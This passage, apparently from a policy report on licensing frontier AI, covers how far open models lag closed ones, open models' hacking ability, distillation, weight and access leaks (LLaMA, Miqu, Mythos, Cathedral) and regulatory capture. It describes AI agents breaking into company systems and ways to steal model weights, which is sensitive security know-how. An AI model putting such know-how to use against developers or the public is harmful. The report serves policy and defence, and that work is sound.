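The gap between public and private benchmarks probably has two causes. First, developers can train on published questions or very similar ones, and open-weight developers seem to do this more. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the leaders, but he considers their models genuinely strong. Second, testers who want to keep their questions secret often test open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them slightly badly, and this makes the gap look larger than it is.

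The choice of tests can reverse the trend. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and finds the opposite: the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. The peak occurs because the index rates DeepSeek-V3 level with Claude 3 Opus. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, compares models on tests chosen for each period and rates DeepSeek-V3 almost level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. No one has shown which set of tests best predicts the harm a model could do.

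Lambert adds that the tests' subjects change every 12 to 18 months. Developers worked first on chat and simple mathematics, then on complex coding, and now increasingly on professional work such as law and accounting. He expects open models to struggle more with the newer tasks because data for them is harder to obtain than code, which is plentiful online. An index of older tests would not show closed models' lead on these tasks.

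Unreleased models make the true lag longer than these comparisons show. All of them measure from when a closed model becomes public, or at least when outsiders have tested it, but its developer may have had the capability for months by then. Epoch notes that leading companies hold back some of their best models for safety or competitive reasons. A regulator could use that extra time if it had access to models during training rather than first hearing of them at launch.

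Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the general lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. This is close to Epoch's figure, although Mozilla campaigns for open source and might be expected to favour a short lag. The evidence suggests a lag of three to six months for general ability, and perhaps up to ten for skills that developers can't practise on published tests.

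### Hacking ability

For a licensing agency, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the lag in general ability, and hacking is the best measured of these. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

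In AISI's internal tests during 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and its networks had no active defenders. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared. At list prices, a long attack on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also an open model.

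AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jumps made in April 2026 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, partly answers that question. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it could build sophisticated attacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch's researchers reached a similar conclusion. In their tests, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders about four or five months before a comparable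 kind of ability was available to download. Barry's figure of six to seven months suggests that GLM-5.3 still trailed in overall hacking skill.

Z.ai also saw the danger. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay was short, given that nobody can reverse the release.

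A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could also filter material on cyberattacks out of the training data. AISI points out that people who hold the weights can often easily undo training that teaches a model to refuse requests, but to restore missing knowledge they have to collect the material and train the model on it. Filtering may remove only part of the ability, though, because a model that writes and repairs software well already has much of what hacking requires. A regulator could require filtering from open-weight developers within its jurisdiction, but developers elsewhere could ignore the requirement.

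### The United States and China

The gap between open-weight and closed models is different from the gap between Chinese and American models, though people often treat them as the same because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and American companies make the best closed ones. Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and American companies publish weights too. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American licensing requirement for open-weight models would restrict Ergo but leave Kimi K3.1 Pro, the stronger model, available.

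In the first half of 2026, American policymakers relied on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article appeared the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a model that beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of front-end coding, the building of the visible parts of websites. The headline was an overstatement, since Raschka's broader index put Kimi K3 95 days behind when Moonshot published the weights later that month. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, still called it the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek-R1, and stressed that Moonshot had far fewer resources than its American rivals.

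Government tests also found a larger gap than press coverage suggested. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at autonomous work. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, and weaker than Opus 4.8. In general ability, China was probably three to six months behind in the second half of 2026, counting only publicly available models.

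### Do Chinese laboratories depend on distillation?

American companies often attribute this short lag to distillation, which here means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. This usually breaks the rival's terms of service, but it is less clear when it breaks the law. It can be done through one account or many, without access to the rival model's weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, that would be 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 40 trillion in the training example used earlier. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it could help a great deal in post-training, where developers use far less data and its quality matters more. The accusation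 does not establish how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

Lambert thinks people who treat distillation as the main cause of Chinese progress have missed how developers now train models. Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning in "environments", which are practice tasks with automatic marking. Leading American laboratories pay suppliers enormous sums for new environments, and the laboratories just behind them, many of them Chinese, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. A ban on distillation would not affect this ordinary market. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains Z.ai's results even more simply, saying that the company is very good at its work and has been building this line of models since 2021.

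The dispute matters for the design of a gate because, if followers rely heavily on answers from the leaders' models, withholding a model or policing accounts more strictly also slows the followers down. Withholding a model gains much less time if they rely mostly on their own skill and purchased data. GLM-5.3 offers some evidence but does not settle the question. Z.ai could hardly have collected answers from Mythos Preview in bulk, since Anthropic had restricted it to selected organisations, yet Z.ai built a model with similar abilities within months. However, it could have used other American models, including Fable 5, which had been on sale since June. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

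### More holders, more risk

Diffusion also increases the number of people who can misuse a capability. Suppose that N holders each have a probability p of misusing it in a given year, and that their decisions are independent. The probability that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each holder's probability of misuse, p, is 1%, the probability that at least one holder misuses the capability is about 5% with five holders and 63% with 100. With 1,000 holders, misuse is almost certain. To bring the risk from 100 holders down to 5%, a regulator would have to cut p twentyfold, to about 0.05%. This growth in risk is the best argument for acting while few organisations have a capability, and it is also why a safeguard at those organisations loses its value after an open-weight release.

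The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption that holders act independently. They may act for the same reason, such as a war or a newly published attack method. If all 100 always acted together, the probability of any misuse would stay at 1% a year, but all 100 would misuse the capability at once. Real behavior lies somewhere between these two cases, so 63% is too high if holders' decisions tend to move together.

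The assumption that every holder has the same p is at least as doubtful. The first five are likely to be large companies with security teams and a reputation to protect, while the next hundred may include criminals who obtained the model to misuse it. A single determined criminal can bring the total probability close to 100%. After an open-weight release, nobody can count the holders or estimate p for each. The formula also leaves out the size of the harm, which depends on what defenders have done in the meantime. Many of the new holders will be defenders who use the same model to find and fix the flaws an attacker would exploit.

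## What happens when model weights or restricted access leak?

Rivals usually need months to match a frontier model through their own work. A leak can give them the same ability much sooner, even when the developer holds every licence the law requires. News reports use "leak" for three kinds of loss that have very different consequences for a regulator: the loss of the weights, unauthorised use of a model that stays on its developer's servers, and the loss of know-how about building one.

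### Weights, access and know-how

Leaked weights are the worst of these losses because nobody can recall the copies. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 security and AI experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*. It concluded that a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, or basic structure, to use the model freely. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

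A licensing agency can fine the developer or withdraw its licence after such a theft, but neither step affects the stolen copy. Monitoring rules no longer reach that copy, and the thief can often remove its refusals, as users can with an open-weight model.

With unauthorised access, the weights stay on the host's servers. The intruder sends requests to the model there, so the host can keep the refusals in place, log the requests and cut the intruder off. A rule that requires monitoring can therefore still help. However, the host has to notice the intruder first, and the intruder keeps anything the model has already produced, such as a working attack on a popular web browser.

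Stolen know-how helps a rival build its own model faster. The rival still needs data, chips and a long training run, so export controls on chips still have some effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the necessary computation about every eight months, so stealing a technique that halves it saves a rival roughly eight months of ordinary progress. The technique might also let the rival train an equally capable model below a compute threshold. The original developer's licence remains in force, but it gives the public less time before rivals catch up.

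Know-how is harder for companies to guard than model weights. They can keep the weights in one place, but according to a RAND study, insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. An engineer can leave with the idea behind a new training method without copying any file.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion parameters, to researchers it had approved. OpenAI kept ChatGPT on its own servers, but Meta let the researchers download the model's weights and relied on them to keep the weights private. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, where users share files directly with one another. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up about 130 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive.

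On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators behind the licensing framework, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had used against wider distribution, and whether it had assessed that risk beforehand. They also asked whether Meta had tracked the copies or sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered offering access through an interface or in a restricted environment of its own. The last question was probably the most useful, because hosted access was the only arrangement Meta could have reversed.

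The senators put "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread, given so few protections. Their letter also acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a commercial version. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July.

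The letter contains little evidence of harm from LLaMA itself. It mentions people who used the model to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. It also cites Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that its makers soon withdrew because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators also reported that LLaMA would write a message in which someone pretends to be the recipient's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. This was a good reason to worry about fraud, but they named no victim. The malware and phishing mentioned in the letter came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosted and could monitor.

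The lack of documented harm is weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because nobody logs what people do with private copies. After Llama 2 was released in July 2023, investigators would have struggled to separate the leak's effects from those of the new model, which anyone could download lawfully. LLaMA was also much weaker than the models of 2026, so even if its leak did no harm, it would be a poor guide to what would happen if the weights of a model like Claude Mythos Preview leaked.

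In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a leaked Mistral model and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. He described the file as a compressed version of an older model that the company had built on Llama 2. Press reports nevertheless rated its performance close to GPT-4's.

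RAND cites the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's model weights as evidence that one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. It does not link either leak to a particular attack. Neither seems to have required a break-in at the developer, since both companies had given the weights to outsiders. A licence that covered only the developer's buildings and networks would not have applied where the weights leaked.

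### Two weeks or more inside Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. It kept the weights and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them were supposed to use the model for cyber defence.

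On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model since the day it launched. The group shared a private channel on the chat service Discord, where they gathered information about unreleased models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* quotes Anthropic as confirming only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic added that it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor's environment.

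Everything else about the group comes from Bloomberg's reporting. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it could use the model. The evidence is weaker for how long it had used the model and why. Bloomberg also reported that the group had at least some help from a contractor's employee. The group said it was motivated by curiosity, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it had not used the model for cyberattacks. Despite the word "leaked" in that headline, none of the reports suggest that the group obtained the weights.

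The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. A week later, CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, reported Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access and had no other access concerns. If the group's access began on launch day, it lasted two to three weeks. The bulletin mentions reports of three individuals, but it dates the launch to 14 April, a week later than other accounts, so its details may be unreliable.

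Anthropic hosted the model, so it could end the access, which Meta could never do with LLaMA. But whatever monitoring Anthropic and its vendor had did not stop the group before a journalist learned of the access. A legal duty to monitor users would have helped only if it had also covered the vendor and required checks for accounts that should not exist.

David Lindner, a security executive at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. The formula for many holders bears this out. Suppose 2,000 people had access and each had one chance in a thousand of letting an outsider in. If they acted independently, the probability of at least one breach would be

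P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Both inputs are invented, but a large group of people is a poor safeguard even if each of them is very trustworthy. Lindner went further and said that if a Discord group could breach the model, China must already have done so. That may be true, but Lindner offered no evidence.

### A recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in one of the company's conference rooms. OpenAI identified one of its engineers as the suspect and told the FBI, which arrested the engineer on 9 October. According to the criminal complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, though the engineer had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera inside, and it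 filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

Prosecutors charged the engineer with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. When the engineer first appeared in court on 13 October, it was unclear whether a lawyer could speak for the defence. The complaint does not state a purpose for the recordings, but *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the FBI is exploring whether the engineer wanted to offer information to the Saudi government. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

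If the allegation is true, the target was know-how. Researchers discuss in meetings which experiments worked and which failed, and a rival can save a great deal of computing power by skipping the failures. Encrypting the weights would not protect these conversations, and a licensing agency that inspects data centres would have no reason to look behind the television in a meeting room.

### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

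Later in October, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic bought from other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post reviewed, the agents could reach meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and workplace messages on Slack. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws.

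Yildirim reports that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic account records. The company said the researchers had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and that they had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

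Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, as good practice requires. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's reporting, includes this exchange and adds that some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models, so know-how may have been within reach even though the weights were not. Anthropic responded much faster than in the Mythos case. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that it had cut off the access the same day and found no sign of other intruders.

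Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security tools to government and business, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic asks governments and customers to trust it with dangerous models. The most useful view comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, who read the draft report at the Post's invitation and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. Stamos thought that every large company has difficulty with outside software connected to its internal systems, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

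OpenAI had a similar embarrassment in September, when friendly hackers showed that flaws in its software had exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study gives regulators a way to specify how secure a laboratory should be. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each based on the most capable attacker it should probably stop.

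| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the measures it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
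| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A laboratory with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen by a bribed employee or from a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

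The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on the large size of the model's weight file. A two-terabyte model could be copied out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. If the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, which gives guards time to notice it. Ordinary answers are a few kilobytes of text, so the server could still send them. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some called it extremely useful, while others thought it would not work and would badly hamper legitimate use. It would do little to protect know-how, because a page of notes is as small as an ordinary answer.

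They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

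No leading laboratory's security level in 2026 is publicly established, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that laboratories do not state theirs publicly. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, though less often than before. Any laboratory that allows this fails a basic requirement of SL2, however good its other defences. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a set of requirements for AI data centres, dates only from May 2026. RAND expected some of the necessary work to take years, so it would be surprising if any laboratory had already reached SL5.

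The October cases offer only indirect evidence. Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems without reaching the weights, which suggests that the company keeps the two separate. But Cathedral's agents had only hours or days, and a state could spend months on the same target. At OpenAI the suspect was an insider, a threat that SL3 is meant to stop but SL2 does not cover. OpenAI says it found the recorder within days, but finding one device is poor evidence of how well a company protects its weights.

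Security is difficult to write into a licence because the agency must decide which attackers a developer has to withstand. *Certified Safe* would require developers to show that their data centres can resist theft. Demanding SL5 in 2024 would in effect have banned frontier training, but an agency that accepts SL3 licenses models that it expects a determined state could steal. It could reasonably choose SL3 for models whose misuse would be harmful but tolerable. For a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, an SL3 licence would protect the public only as long as no capable state made stealing the model a priority.

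### What the absence of a confirmed theft is worth

Access controls failed repeatedly in 2026, at a vendor and in ordinary business software, yet none of these incidents ended in a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is some evidence that criminals have not stolen one, since they would probably sell the model, publish it or use it so heavily that someone noticed. It is much weaker evidence that states have not. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. An intelligence service that had copied a model's weights would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, so a regulator could continue to restrict access to the model without knowing that a foreign government already had it.

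## How could companies capture the regulator, and how would anyone tell?

Unlike bypass or a leak, regulatory capture can make a licensing agency fail even if every developer obeys it. Economists and political scientists have studied capture in other industries for more than fifty years. They still disagree about how common it is, partly because a captured regulator can look much like one that is mistaken, short of staff or doing what elected politicians want.

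### Stigler's theory

The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. Unlike companies, the state can compel people, so an industry gains a great deal if it can direct that power.

Industries might seek subsidies, limits on new rivals, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer limits on new rivals over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938.

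Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Stigler estimated that America's oil import quotas cost $5 billion or more a year, or about $25 per person. Few people would study energy policy to save $25, but the refiners had a strong reason to lobby. Voters also can't decide each issue separately, so they elect representatives and leave them wide discretion.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so railways had the most to gain from strict limits in states where the average rail journey was short. The data roughly fit this prediction. For every extra 100 miles of average rail haul, a state's limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000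 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. That rule is hard to explain as a way to protect the roads. However, states with better roads also tended to allow heavier trucks, as a regulator acting for the public would, so Stigler's figures suggest mixed motives.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though later writers made it the standard reference on the subject. Opponents of AI legislation still rely on it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Stigler to argue that companies like Google and Facebook would probably shape any rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would rather leave AI to the general law of contract, injury and crime.

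### Keeping rivals out, or weakening the rules

Stigler was mostly describing entry-barrier capture, in which established companies use regulation against competitors. A licence can favour them even if nobody planned it, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for every company. Suppose tests, security and paperwork cost $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend 20%. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms, which aimed to make American banks safer but imposed costs that drove many smaller banks out of business. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views the post summarises, concludes that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms.

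Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules or enforcement. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture and think it accounts for most of the alarm about capture in recent decades. (Carpenter later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*.) Stigler's followers usually recommended deregulation, but that doesn't solve the problem if the industry's aim was to escape regulation.

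Corrosive capture is the more dangerous kind for a regime with a single safeguard, because a lenient agency lets a dangerous model through and nothing else stops the harm. An agency that favours large companies harms the public by reducing competition, but it may still refuse a dangerous model. The same agency could do both, burdening newcomers with paperwork while being lenient with the companies it knows well.

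Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely. They expect weak capture to be fairly common and strong capture to be much rarer. Evidence that companies influenced an AI agency would therefore usually be a reason to reform the agency, and only occasionally to close it.

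### Information, jobs and shared assumptions

Companies can influence an agency without bribery when its regulators rely on developers for information and have few independent experts to consult. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for big technology companies or received money from them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified. The study found that the technology industry supplied the overwhelming majority of participants. This gave companies many chances to define the problem, but it does not prove that they changed any senator's mind.

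*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. The study analysed 2,664 substantive comments sent to US agencies in 40 consultations on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. But the study did not cover private meetings, where a company would more naturally share unpublished test results.

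Companies can also gain influence through the revolving door, the movement of people between government and industry. An official who hopes for a job at a company may avoid offending it, and a former official who joins one knows whom to contact in government. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, give the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a Mistral shareholder and adviser. But hiring from industry can also help a regulator, since an agency that refuses to do so may find hardly anyone who understands frontier models.

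Regulators may also come to share the industry's assumptions by dealing with it every day. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and officials may not notice it happening. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, was counting on it in 1892, when he advised a railway president in a letter not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would grow friendlier to the railways with age. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what Olney expected to happen.

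### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too easily, often because a company had a motive or happened to benefit. Under their test, anyone who alleges capture should show that:

1. there is a defensible account of the public interest, specific enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong;
2. policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
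3. the industry intended this and took action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

The public interest is the hardest part to establish. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. By this standard, an agency is captured if it departs from its statute to please an industry. The test works well for a drug or aviation agency with a clear mandate, but less well if the industry helped write the statute, or in a field like frontier AI in the United States, where many commitments are voluntary and there is no licensing statute to depart from.

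The third requirement is strict because other explanations are common. Officials may have made a mistake, or the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that their standard will miss some real cases, since companies rarely document an attempt to corrupt policy. Historians can accept that, but a legislature designing a gate should not wait for such proof. It can limit the jobs officials take after leaving and require them to disclose their meetings while in office.

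### Aircraft and oil rigs

*Certified Safe* takes aircraft certification as its model, but that system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. One of these aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design. As Good Morning America explains, the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated. Boeing employees therefore checked some of Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf.

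The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the Democratic majority's staff wrote in 2020, found "inherent conflicts of interest" in this arrangement. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of the employees acting for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. The company also withheld a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to react to a fault, when federal guidance assumed four. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". The committee blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

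This case meets the first two parts of the test fairly easily. Everyone agrees that the public interest lay in safe aircraft, and certification fell short of it. The third part is more complicated, because hiding a test result from a regulator is different from winning it over. Delegation made the deception easier, but Congress had chosen delegation, and the FAA would have needed many more engineers without it. An AI agency would be under even more pressure to delegate, since it would have fewer experts to recruit and no long-established standards to apply.

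The US Minerals Management Service is a more doubtful example. Until 2010, it leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. Commentators quickly said that the industry had captured the agency. They had some evidence. The Interior Department's inspector general found that inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

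Carpenter and Moss call such diagnoses plausible but far from proven. The misconduct in Louisiana does not explain why the rules for deep-water wells were weak. In a chapter of their book, Christopher Carrigan argues that the agency largely gave elected politicians the increases in drilling and revenue they wanted. The government later split the agency so that the officials who inspected rigs no longer collected the royalties. An AI regulator told to promote both safety and national leadership in AI would face a similar conflict, even if no company lobbied it.

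### What 17 experts saw

The most direct evidence on AI comes from 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They asked their interviewees, mostly American experts from government, research and civil society, which channels of influence mattered in AI policy.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
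|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or give them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or share only favourable examples | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
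| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of a standards body | 1 |
| Information overload | Submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |

The revolving door came up in fewer than seven interviews. Some experts thought it was not yet a serious problem but would become one once there were rules to interpret. One compared the field with nuclear energy in the 1950s because few credible specialists were both independent of the industry and uninterested in joining it.

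Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of those thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The earlier example supports this view for the largest developers, since its $20 million compliance bill would add only 2% to the cost of such a run. The same bill would matter far more to smaller developers, which is a good reason to exempt them. California's SB 53 already exempts them from its heaviest duties.

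Interviews are good for finding out how influence works, because much of it happens in private. A former congressional staff member explained that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have far more data than their critics. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and donations in four, but these counts do not measure how often companies use each channel or how well it works. The interviewer also showed people a list of channels before asking about them, which may have reminded them of some they would not have raised themselves. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

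### Money, and one European code

Spending on AI policy has grown quickly. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta's total overstates its lobbying on AI because it covers many other subjects.

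Campaign spending is even larger. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Silicon Valley investors and executives were putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise unlimited sums. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a group on the other side. The industry is divided over regulation, so its influence could make an AI law stricter or looser.

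None of these sums show what the money bought. Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of influence in 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, but they say the study does not measure how far capture occurs. Their definition is also very broad. One of the two most common categories is breaking existing laws or interpreting them contentiously, on subjects such as copyright and privacy. A company that ignores a law is bypassing it, which requires no influence over the regulator.

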